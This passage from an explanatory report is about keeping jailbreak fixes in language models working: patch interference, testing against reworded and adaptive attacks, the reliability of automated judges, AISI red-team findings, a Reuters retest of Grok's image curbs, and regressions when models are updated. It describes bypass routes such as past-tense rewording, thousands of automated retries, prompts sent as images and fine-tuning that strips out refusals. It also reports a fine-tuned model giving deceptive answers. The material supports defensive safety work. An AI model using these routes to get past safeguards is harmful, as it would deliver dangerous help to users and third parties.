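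A general knowledge test can miss this kind of damage. With CAST, Llama 8B lost only 0.07 percentage points on MMLU but 26.3 points on harmless neighbours. CAST probably stayed off for most exam questions, which look nothing like jailbreaks. With AdaSteer, Mistral 7B kept answering 96% of harmless neighbours but lost nearly 12 points on MMLU. The preservation score counts any answer that isn't a refusal, even a poor one, so a developer needs both tests.

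The harmless neighbours also help show what a repair reacts to. AlphaSteer on Llama 8B mostly refused harmless prompts that had the same form as the attack, while CAST on Gemma 4B refused more of those that shared the attack's words. In the shop, AlphaSteer's mistake would affect a parent who asks for a bedtime story, and CAST's would affect a customer who asks whether staff get a discount.

No method was best on every model. On Llama-4-Scout, a much larger model, AST became one of the methods that caused the least overblocking. With it, the model still answered 94.5% of harmless neighbours but refused only 62.5% of harmful prompts. AlphaSteer, which had caused the least overblocking on average in the smaller models, caused the most on Llama-4-Scout. Developers therefore have to repeat the test on their own models.

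The scores are also somewhat uncertain. When a different language model wrote the neighbours, the average ranking of the methods stayed the same, but some individual scores moved by about ten points. The classifier that identified refusals matched human judgments 92.6% of the time. It missed refusals more often than it reported ones that weren't there, so overblocking may be slightly worse than measured.

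PatchBench tested only steering, so it doesn't show whether refusal training or a learned prefix would do better. It used one steering setup per model for all 50 of that model's failures. A developer that fixes jailbreaks as they are reported will make many separate changes, and PatchBench leaves the question of how those changes affect one another to future work.

### Many repairs in one model

Arif and colleagues have some of the most direct evidence that patches can undo each other. They trained prefixes to patch Llama 2 against toxic language, then gender bias, then harmful requests. To test for toxicity, they measured the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic answer in 25 attempts. This share was 100% without a patch and 43% after the first one. After the other two, it rose back to 85% when they kept training the same prefix, and to 93% when they froze each prefix and added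 another. The last patch worked well in both cases, with safe responses to at least 94% of harmful requests.

Averaging three separately trained prefixes did not work. The toxic share was 99%, and the model responded safely to only 8% of harmful requests, compared with 10% without a patch.

Mixing old training examples into the new training is a common remedy for forgetting. In an experiment with only the first two problems, this kept the text more fluent, but the toxic share rose to 58% with or without it. *Patching LLMs Like Software* still concludes that developers can combine patches by placing them one after another, which is hard to reconcile with the 93% result.

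Repairs for different jailbreaks may conflict less than these did, since they all push the model towards refusing. *DELMAN* reports four edits in a row, each for a different category of harm, and no later edit weakened an earlier one. But the test covered only four edits and counted only successful attacks, so a long series of repairs could still make the model refuse far too much, even if every earlier repair held.

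Changes made for other reasons can also weaken a repair. Developers sometimes steer a model to adjust its style or personality rather than its safety. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that this can make jailbreaks easier when the steering direction partly opposes the refusal direction. In the two-number example, a change of (3, −2) alters the style but lowers the number linked to refusal by 2. Removing the second part leaves (3, 0), which keeps most of the intended change. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes an automated way to find and remove the harmful part, which worked even against kinds of attack not used in the search.

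Researchers have tested much longer series of changes in model editing, which updates individual facts in the weights, such as the name of a president. They treat one layer as a table that maps subjects to facts, and calculate a change to the weights that gives the new fact for one subject and disturbs the others as little as possible. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, made 10,000 such edits to a Llama model. When they applied the edits one after another, two leading methods had failed after 2,000, and the model's general language ability had also declined sharply. The edits still worked when they calculated all 10,000 together.

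Methods that make edits one at a time fail because each edit builds on weights that earlier edits have distorted. Liu and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, the accumulated change grows in proportion to the number of edits if a method ignores earlier ones, and with the logarithm of that number if it partly accounts for them. They then derived an update that keeps a running summary of all past edits and gives the same result as calculating all the edits together. Its worst-case change doesn't grow with the number of edits.

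*Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) found another part of the explanation in models that handle both images and text, where later edits kept changing the same small group of weights and gradually overwrote earlier edits. A model can also fail without forgetting earlier edits. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), one method did as badly on its most recent edits as on its first, which suggests that the accumulated edits were interfering with each other.

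*More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports a method that still worked after two million edits, so collapse isn't inevitable. But fixing a jailbreak is harder than editing a fact. A factual edit concerns a known subject with one correct answer, while a model repaired against a jailbreak has to recognise the attack in new wording and still answer similar harmless requests.

The editing results still support Wang and colleagues' choice to go back to the original model each time and train it on the whole collection of attacks. This takes longer with every round, so a developer might use a prefix or steering as a temporary patch and remove it once the next full training run covers the same failure. The collection should also include harmless requests that resemble the attacks, because a model can pass every stored attack by refusing too much.

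## Testing whether a fix holds against reworded attacks

The online shop tested its first filter with a single prompt and missed the Portuguese version. A fuller test has four steps:

1. The tester replays the original prompt many times.
2. The tester runs held-out variants, meaning reworded attacks that nobody used in building the fix.
3. Skilled testers who know about the fix try to get around it, and change their approach as they learn what it blocks.
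4. The tester repeats all of this on the system that customers actually use, with the same model, filters, instructions and account settings.

It also helps to replay the original attack on the unrepaired system. If it fails there too, something is wrong with the test, perhaps a badly copied prompt, and its failure on the repaired system is not evidence that the fix works.

### Held-out variants

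Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that putting harmful requests in the past tense got past the refusal training of many leading models. They then trained one of those models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to refuse reworded versions of 50 harmful requests and tested it on 50 different ones. Before this training, the rewording worked on 74% of the test requests. Afterward, it worked on 24% when refusals made up 2% of the training examples, and on none when they made up 5%. At 5%, however, the model also refused 22% of a set of borderline harmless requests, up from 3% before the training.

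The repaired model was tested on new requests, but they were reworded in the same way as its training examples. The result therefore shows that the fix carried over to new requests, but not whether it would stop a different rewording. The Rapid Response benchmark tested both, and its best filter let through far more attacks when the attack strategy changed. PatchBench's harmful variants provide a similar test for repairs inside a model, though they stay fairly close to the original prompt.

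Held-out variants are more convincing when they come from a different source than the training data. To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI assembled a fixed set of jailbreaks written by attacking models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had contributed nothing to Astra's training data. Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts (95% confidence interval 95.6% to 98.7%), while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%.

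The gap between the two models probably overstates the improvement. OpenAI had told the attackers to break earlier GPT models, so most of the prompts in the set target weaknesses in Astra's predecessors. A prompt tuned to one model will often do worse on another, even if the other is no safer. The same problem affects any developer that tests a fix on attacks it collected because they beat the old version.

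Once a developer has adjusted the fix to stop the held-out variants that got through, those variants are training material, and the next test needs new ones.

### Attackers who respond to the fix

A stored set of variants doesn't change when the developer adds a filter, but an attacker will look for a way around it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences.

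Many of the original evaluations had reused prompts from older papers. Those prompts had worked on some earlier model, and blocking them shows little about whether a defence will stop the next attack. Nasr and colleagues argue that a tester should assume an attacker who knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. This is the usual assumption in computer security, and it makes the test hard. But the result shows only whether somebody can break the defence, and a developer may also want to know how long that takes.

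Since then, the largest developers have become much better at stopping older attacks. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) tried four of them on GPT-5.6 Sol with a standard set of 50 harmful requests, and none worked. The paper's own attack, which the researchers had already disclosed, still succeeded on 36% or 38% of the requests, depending on which automated judge scored the answers. That was well below its success rate on earlier models, so the updates had helped. But a developer that tested only the four older attacks would have reported a 0% success rate for attackers.

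The pattern was similar in 2024. One well-known automated attack worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to its successor, GPT-4o. The new rewording worked on 65% of requests to GPT-4o, according to the same judge.

Adapting an attack doesn't always make it much more successful. *AgentDyn* (2026) studied prompt injection, a related attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Standard templates succeeded at most 5% of the time against three recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Attacks adapted by hand succeeded between 2.1% and 5.6% of the time. *AgentDyn* takes this as a sign that attacks have fallen behind defences. It could also mean that these adaptations were weak, which is hard to rule out when few attacks succeed.

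*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared four families of jailbreak attack. The three that relied on feedback or persuasion produced 97% of the confirmed successes against Fable 5 and 94% of those against Opus 4.8. A test limited to the remaining family would have made both models look much safer than they were.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the shop runs 300 independent attacks and its fix stops them all. The attacks' true success rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of all 300 failing would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at any higher rate the chance would be smaller. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound on the success rate. Dividing three by the number of clean trials approximates this bound, so the shop would need about 3,000 clean trials to bring it down to 0.1%.

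An attacker who can keep trying will probably get past a fix that fails 1% of the time. If attempts are independent, the probability that the fix blocks 100 in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The shop's fix could therefore pass its test of 300 attacks and still probably fail against a patient customer in an afternoon. To be 95% confident that an attacker has less than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, the shop would need about 5,800 trials with no successful attack.

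An attacker can also easily make more than a hundred attempts by automating them. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) who, after the system refused, sent it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe for a lethal mixture.

Reports measure attack success in different ways. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* divides successes by attempts, including repeated attempts at the same request. On this measure, a single persuasive message succeeded 0.42% of the time against Fable 5 and 3% of the time against Opus 4.8. If attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 34% against Fable 5 and 95% against Opus 4.8. In one of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, an attacker is allowed several attempts, and the model passes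 only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every one. A single failure in 100 attempts would be enough to fail this kind of test, even though it would barely change the success rate per attempt.

### Attempts that depend on one another

These calculations assume that each attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened in the others. That isn't true in practice, partly because some requests are much easier to get answered than others. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried their rewording on GPT-4o, it worked on 57% of requests at the first attempt. If every attempt at every request had an independent 57% chance, four attempts would have been enough for about 97% of requests. But even after 20 attempts the figure was only 88%, because every attempt failed on the remaining 12%.

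This also affects the upper bound. Suppose the shop's 300 trials consist of ten attempts at each of 30 requests. If all ten attempts at a request always came out the same way, the shop would in effect have run only 30 trials, and the upper bound would be nearly 10%. The effective number of trials is probably somewhere between 30 and 300. A tester with a fixed budget therefore learns more from trying new requests and new wordings than from repeating old ones.

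Attackers also learn from failure, so later attempts can succeed more often than earlier ones. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) set a group of cooperating attack programs against GPT-4o for 15 rounds. They succeeded a third of the time in the first two rounds and 73% of the time in the last. Measuring only the first two rounds and assuming that attempts were independent would have underestimated the success rate in later rounds.

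OpenAI sometimes suspends accounts after reviewing them, so an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts may lose the account before one succeeds. Suspension doesn't stop someone who develops a reliable prompt elsewhere and uses it once. A tester should therefore report how many attempts a success took and how many of those the live system would have allowed.

### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

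Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of answers, so testers usually have an automated judge decide which ones are harmful. The judge is either a classifier trained for this or a general language model with written instructions. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared both kinds with human judgments of 596 answers. The trained classifier caught 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. Three general models flagged fewer harmless answers on the whole, but the best of them caught only 65% of the harmful answers and the worst caught 6%.

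A test with no reported successes is weaker evidence that a fix holds if the judge misses some harmful answers. If the judge catches 65% of them, 300 trials with no reported success give an upper bound of about 1.5% on the attack success rate, instead of the 1% a perfect judge would give. If it catches 6%, the bound rises to about 17%, which is very little evidence that the fix holds.

False alarms matter more once a fix is working. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers. Before the fix, when perhaps half of all attacks succeed, these errors hardly change the total. After a perfect fix, the judge would still wrongly flag about six answers in 300 trials. When successes are rare, a person can read every flagged answer. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand to catch such errors.

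*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges became less reliable when the attack or the model changed, partly because some attacks produce garbled answers unlike the ones used to check the judge. A fix also changes the model's answers, so a judge that did well on the old system may do badly on the repaired one. The developer should therefore check the judge again by having people label a sample of the repaired system's answers.

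Judges can also disagree widely about the same attack. One version of the attack in *For Research Purpose Only* succeeded on 8% of requests to GPT-5.6 Sol according to one judge and 50% according to another. A developer aiming for a success rate of at most 10% could pass or fail depending on which judge it used.

Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions of success. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 had a "technical success rate" of 40%, but none of the answers contained anything a criminal could use. The model had reinterpreted the request harmlessly, given general educational material or pointed out the jailbreak. GPT-4o's technical rate was 61%, and 46% of the attacks on it produced answers that were actually harmful. A tester who recorded only technical success would have thought the two models fairly similar.

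The attacker can fail as well, and a careless test will count that as a success for the defence. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a benchmark for medical chatbots, used a Claude model to write the attacks in one set of conversations. By the fourth turn, the attacking model was refusing 54% of the time. The test passed these refusals to the defending model as if they were attacks and scored its polite replies as normal turns, which made the defence look better than it was. Checking a sample of the attacks before looking at the answers would have exposed this.

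### What the UK AI Security Institute found

AISI tests safeguards for several large developers, often before release. It found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The jailbreak got the model to produce forbidden content for every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied, including during long agentic tasks.

OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. But the version it gave AISI for the retest had a configuration problem, so AISI couldn't check whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI reports that they blocked all the verified, serious cybersecurity jailbreaks from separate tests by other outside teams. That is useful evidence, but those were different attacks, so the public still has no independent confirmation that OpenAI fixed the most important jailbreak the card describes.

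AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI, which changed the system in response. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

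Both parts of that account can be true, and most fixes have the same limits. OpenAI dealt with the reported attacks, but AISI saw no reason to think that the same harmful capability was out of reach. A reader can be fairly confident that a particular reported jailbreak was fixed, but not that a skilled team could no longer get help with a cyberattack.

AISI's testers had advantages that ordinary attackers lack. They could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and learn immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An equally skilled outsider without this access might need days or weeks to do what took AISI six hours. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI also switched off some protections so that AISI could test the others separately. Testing them separately finds weaknesses faster, but a jailbreak that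 works with one layer off needs to be tested again with every layer on.

GPT-6 Astra did better in its outside tests. Four private red-teaming organisations, which also had extra access, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which were that it produce forbidden help and leave the model able to carry out the task. But they missed the further jailbreaks mentioned earlier, which OpenAI found in its own searches.

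### Measuring how long an attack takes

If skilled testers nearly always get through, the time they need may be more informative than whether they succeed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to break the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, using an already public attack. Breaking the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours and a new attack, roughly 40 times as much effort. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

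This is the best evidence that safeguards can improve greatly without becoming unbreakable. For keeping known jailbreaks fixed, the change in attack method matters as much as the increase in time. The public attack that broke the first system in minutes was not enough to break the second, so the testers had to devise a new one.

However, the comparison covers only two systems and one field, the one in which companies had invested most. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. He attributes the gains to deliberate investment in safeguards rather than to increases in the models' capabilities. AISI's data support him, since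 a model's score on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the differences in robustness.

Davies calls time a rough measure. It depends on who is attacking, what access they have and what they learned on the last system. A developer could make progress without the hours changing if the testers improved equally fast. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which may make later expert hours harder to compare with earlier ones.

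For the same reason, the six hours for GPT-5.5 don't show that progress stopped after the seven-hour result. The later test covered cybersecurity, where many legitimate requests resemble harmful ones, and the testers had about another year of practice. A fairer test of one fix would give the same team the same access to the system before and after the fix, and count how many hours they need to find a new successful attack each time.

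### Retesting Grok's image restrictions

Outsiders can also retest a fix without any special access. People had used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised pictures of women and children from real photographs. In January 2026, the social network X said it had taken technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

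For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tested Grok's new curbs by submitting clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asking for sexualised or humiliating versions. They often added that the person had not consented. According to the Irish Examiner's version of the story, *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Grok produced the images in 45 of 55 attempts (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and in 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time.

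These requests were jailbreaks only in a loose sense, since the reporters stated openly what they wanted. The plain requests got through two times in three, which is enough to show that the safeguard is weak without adaptive testing.

The fall from 82% to 67% is harder to interpret. With so few attempts, a difference that large would appear about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. X and xAI didn't answer questions about whether they had altered the system between the two batches. Some of the 24 failures may not have been refusals. Grok sometimes returned a generic error or a picture of a different person, and described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases.

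X's announcement and the reporters' results may both be accurate, because they concern different parts of the product. Reuters found that Grok's public account on X had stopped producing the earlier flood of images, but the chatbot still made them on request. The reporters' locations, in the United States and Britain, could also have affected the results, because X had announced further restrictions only for places where such images are illegal. A company that tested only the public account could have concluded that the fix worked, even though anyone could still get the images from the chatbot.

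## Carrying fixes over to a new or updated model

Even when a developer tests a fix thoroughly, it does so on one version of a model, which may soon be replaced. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on an August update to ChatGPT's models, compares the update with versions from May and June. OpenAI replaced the August update in October. Any of these changes could undo a fix even if nobody had changed the fix itself, as happened when the online shop moved to a new model and the bedtime-story prompt worked again.

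### Why an update can undo a fix

Refusal training stores a fix in one model's weights. A successor trained from scratch starts without that fix and will refuse the old jailbreak only if it learns to during its own training.

Smaller updates start from the old weights, but further training can still weaken refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) got GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with nearly any harmful instruction by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened refusals, though less. Qi later found that refusals depend mostly on an answer's first few words. This may explain the weakening, since any training that changes how a model begins its answers can undo its refusals.

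Training a model for one narrow task can also change behaviour that the developer had no reason to recheck. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave hostile or deceptive answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This result is a good reason to rerun old attacks in every field after an update to one field, although the study did not test whether old jailbreaks return.

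Some updates give attackers a new way to deliver a jailbreak. If an update lets the shop's assistant read photographs, a customer can send the bedtime-story prompt as a picture of a handwritten note, and a filter that checks only typed text will miss it. Web browsing and other tools create a similar problem because they bring in text that the old filters may never check.

A more capable model may also understand an attack that its predecessor couldn't. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) found that a type of disguised request worked on GPT-4 but not on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was too weak to decode it reliably. A tester who had recorded that attack as "blocked" on GPT-3.5 Turbo would later report a regression on GPT-4, although nobody had ever fixed the attack. It therefore helps to record whether the model refused, a filter stopped the answer, or the answer was nonsense.

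An unchanged filter can become less effective when the model is updated. A classifier that checks answers was trained on the old model's answers, and the new model may write in a different style or format. The developer also chose the classifier's threshold using the old model's traffic, so it may miss different attacks and block different harmless answers.

### What carries over

How much work it takes to carry a fix over depends mostly on where the developer put it. A text filter can run alongside any model, but a fix calculated from one model's weights or activations is normally useless in another.

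| Part of the fix | After a change of model |
|---|---|
| List of known prompts, or a check for a fixed string in answers | Works as before |
| Rules for reviewing and suspending accounts | Work as before |
| Separate classifier that reads text | Still runs, but its threshold needs a new test |
| Written instructions, or a library of example refusals | Easy to copy, but the new model may follow them less closely |
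| Learned prefix, steering direction or activation monitor | Needs new training or new measurements |
| Refusal training | Needs repeating, though the old training examples are still useful |
| Stored attacks and their variants | Still usable as tests and as training material |

OpenAI deployed the August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna with the safeguards it had developed for the July versions. The old and new versions had similar cybersecurity abilities, so the harm from a missed attack had probably not changed much. GPT-6 Astra was much more capable at cybersecurity than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had to train new activation monitors for it.

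The stored attack prompts are probably the most valuable part to keep, because a developer can use them to rebuild the rest. A developer that kept the repaired weights but lost the prompts could not teach the next model the same refusals or notice that they were missing.

### Building a regression suite

The shop could start its regression suite with the English and Portuguese prompts and run both before every model change. A large developer needs a fuller record of each attack, since many attacks depend on more than one message. The record should include the whole conversation, the standing instructions, any tools the model could use and the type of account. It should also include a severity rating, a few variants, and a definition of success, so that later testers judge the attack the same way.

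The tester then runs every attack against both the bare model and the complete system, because a filter that still works can hide the fact that the model has started to comply.

Suppose a developer has 500 stored attacks. The old model blocks 490 of them (98%) and the new one blocks 492 (98.4%), so the new model looks slightly safer. But eight attacks that the old model blocked now succeed:

| | New model blocks | New model fails |
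|---|---|---|
| **Old model blocked** | 482 | 8 |
| **Old model failed** | 10 | 0 |

The new model blocks all ten attacks that worked on the old model, but the eight attacks that work now are all ones the old model blocked. The averages show only the net improvement of two attacks, so they would be the same if the new model had fixed two attacks and introduced no regressions.

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the total number of cases, which here is 8/500, or 1.6%.

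The idea comes from research on making updates compatible with earlier versions. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied people who make decisions with advice from an AI system and gradually learn when to trust it. A more accurate version can lead these people into worse decisions if it makes errors where the old version was reliable. Bansal and colleagues measured compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, and they penalised new errors during training.

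In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) reduced negative flips in image recognition, where a new model misclassifies images that the old one got right. They trained the new model to imitate the old one, with more weight on images that the old one had classified correctly. A developer might similarly train a new model to imitate the old model's refusals of stored jailbreak attacks. The developer would have to leave out attacks that the old model answered, or the new model would learn to answer them too.

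Counting flips is harder with language models, because the same model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Suppose an attack works one time in ten on both the old model and the new one. If the tester runs it once on each, there is a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) that the old model blocks it and the new one doesn't. With 500 such attacks, the tester would count about 45 regressions even though the new model is no more vulnerable to them than the old one.

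The tester can estimate this noise by running the whole suite twice on the old model and counting the attacks whose results change. Any attack whose result differs between the old and new models then needs more runs. If the old model blocked it 20 times out of 20 and the new one blocks it 12 times out of 20, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Some flips also matter much more than others. The return of one universal jailbreak could easily outweigh ten small repairs, so a developer might refuse to release a model with any confirmed regression on the most severe attacks, even if its average results are good.

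### From ChatGPT in 2023 to GPT-6 Astra

Outsiders began to study changes between model versions in 2023, when many users believed OpenAI's models were getting worse. Willison (2023) quoted the company's official reply that the models in its API did not change without notice. He noted that the reply did not cover ChatGPT, which he suspected OpenAI updated more often.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They asked each version 100 sensitive questions, first plainly and then with a well-known jailbreak. With the jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions in March and 31% in June. GPT-3.5 only dropped from 100% to 96%, so the progress on GPT-4 had not carried over to the other model that OpenAI was updating at the same time. GPT-3.5 also answered more of the plain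 questions in June (8%, up from 2%), but with 100 questions that rise could be chance.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger improvement than GPT-3.5's. Most of that gain must be real repairs, but we can't tell from the two figures how many regressions came with them. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests. If both models faced the same requests and Sol also failed on all of those, there were no regressions. At the other extreme, if Sol refused all of them, Astra lost about one in seven of Sol's refusals (8.5/59).

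That worst case is unlikely, given that OpenAI found no material regressions when it reran old attacks. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) doesn't report how many old attacks OpenAI reran or how many times it ran each one. A few minor jailbreaks could also have returned without counting as "material".

### The August update and GPT-6.2

For the August update of GPT-5.6, OpenAI published scores for eight categories of forbidden content. It tested the bare models on difficult requests based on real conversations, chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. The scores are the percentage of answers that were not unsafe. Five of the categories were:

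| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5, May | GPT-5.5, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 93.4 | 95.7 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 99.7 |
| Violent crime | 90.1 | 91.3 | 95.9 | 96.7 | 95.9 |
| Extremism | 94.3 | 92.5 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 90.6 |
| Sexual content | 88.8 | 83.6 | 98.9 | 97.0 | 91.4 |
| Gore | 81.2 | 60.4 | 79.7 | 82.7 | 76.5 |

The table shows how unevenly safety changes from one version to the next, although the requests it covers aren't necessarily jailbreaks. The move from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.5 reduced unsafe answers about crime, but the score for gore fell by about 21 points. Two later updates restored the gore score, which then partly declined again in the August version. Between June and August, scores fell in six of the eight categories, although OpenAI considers only the declines for gore and sexual content statistically significant.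 It applied an extra filter to stop graphic sexual content from reaching users.

The August version's score in simulated conversations about self-harm also fell, from 96.7% to 90.1%, which OpenAI considers a significant regression. However, OpenAI saw no increase in bad answers when it tried the model with real users. The simulated users were deliberately difficult, so the model may have become worse in a few hard conversations but not in ordinary ones. OpenAI said it would investigate the difference.

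OpenAI tested jailbreaks separately, with attackers who adapted to the model's answers over several turns. It reports that the August models did about as well as recent predecessors, but calls the results "directional rather than definitive". Because the attackers adapt to each model, the old and new versions don't face the same prompts, so the test can't show whether a particular old attack works again. AISI had also found universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests of the original GPT-5.6, so a model could do as well as its predecessor and still be vulnerable to them.

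GPT-6 Sol and Luna resisted adaptive attackers more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, regardless of how many attempts the attackers had, according to 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on the October release.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November with two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI had seen regressions in jailbreak resistance during testing and adjusted which high-risk requests both models refuse. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the company for reporting this plainly but describes the problem as only partly mitigated.

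A new model version can lose almost all of the refusals that earlier versions gave to a set of harmful requests. SecureBio, an outside organisation that assesses biological risks, tested models on requests for help evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). With OpenAI's biology classifiers switched off, earlier pre-release models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused every request, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1%.

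SecureBio reported this to OpenAI on 30 October, four days after first getting access. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the one without classifiers again refused every request. The public release followed eleven days later.

With the full safeguards on, the system had blocked 100% of the requests throughout. A regression suite run only on the complete product would therefore have missed that the model itself had almost entirely stopped refusing on this task. That change would have mattered whenever a user got past the classifiers with a jailbreak or had a trusted account with the classifiers switched off.

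The 2.1% figure makes the early model look somewhat worse than it was, because in some cases the model replaced the dangerous material with something harmless before helping. SecureBio warns that this help could still transfer to dangerous material. The test also used only direct requests from a single benchmark, so it doesn't show how the model's resistance to disguised requests had changed.

### Individual attacks in the published scores

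Readers can't track an old jailbreak across these reports. OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, datasets and automated judges change. Comparisons within a single card are more reliable, but they may use a later version of the old model than the one OpenAI first released. If OpenAI repaired the old model in the meantime, the new model is compared with the repaired version, and a reader who remembers the original score may wrongly conclude that performance declined.

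Developers also retire old tests. The August report still included a set of known prompt injection attacks, on which the listed models scored 99.8% or 100%. In September, OpenAI dropped that set and another from the Astra card because recent models nearly always passed them. Such a test can't measure much further progress, but it can still detect regressions, since any failure would be a departure from recent results. OpenAI may well still run these tests internally.

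A developer could publish more without helping attackers. The two-by-two table for the 500 stored attacks shows how many repairs were lost but contains no prompts. The developer could publish one such table for each severity level, with separate results for the bare model and the full system.

### Copies that an update doesn't reach

A fix in the newest model does not protect people who use an older one. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT in August, it kept the July versions in ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex. The name "GPT-5.6 Sol" then referred to two different models, so a tester who found that an attack no longer worked in one product could not assume that it failed in the others.

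Companies usually run an old model alongside its replacement while customers switch, according to the trade publication VKTR. Customers who have built their own products on a model have to do much of the migration work themselves, which gives them a reason to delay it.

ZURB, a design company, says that Claude Opus 4.6, an older model that Anthropic still offered, produced explicit sexual content in response to ten out of ten direct requests, although Anthropic's rules forbid it. A researcher reported this through Anthropic's bug bounty and received only automated replies. The model was handling about 1.17 million requests a day in August and was also available through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. The account is second-hand and the test was small, but if the true success rate were below about 74%, there would be less than a 5% chance of ten successes in ten attempts.

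The developer can still put a new text classifier in front of old models that it runs itself, without changing their weights, or it can retire those models early and accept the complaints. It then needs to record a separate result for each stored attack on every version still in service.

Developers who publish a model's weights have no such options, because they cannot patch copies already in use and anyone who runs a copy can leave out the filters. People can also fine-tune their copy, and the ten-example experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed that this may be enough to remove its refusals. These developers therefore have to test before release, because later fixes protect only people who choose to install them.

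### Holding back a release

A developer that controls access to its model can delay release until the safeguards are ready. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks in the summer of 2026 while it strengthened protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model.

In an essay published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described two delays that are easy to confuse, one of which concerns training. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that no specific incident prompted the decision.

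The other delay was to model releases and is more directly relevant to jailbreaks. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) treats the two delays as one, but it quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) also reports this pause.

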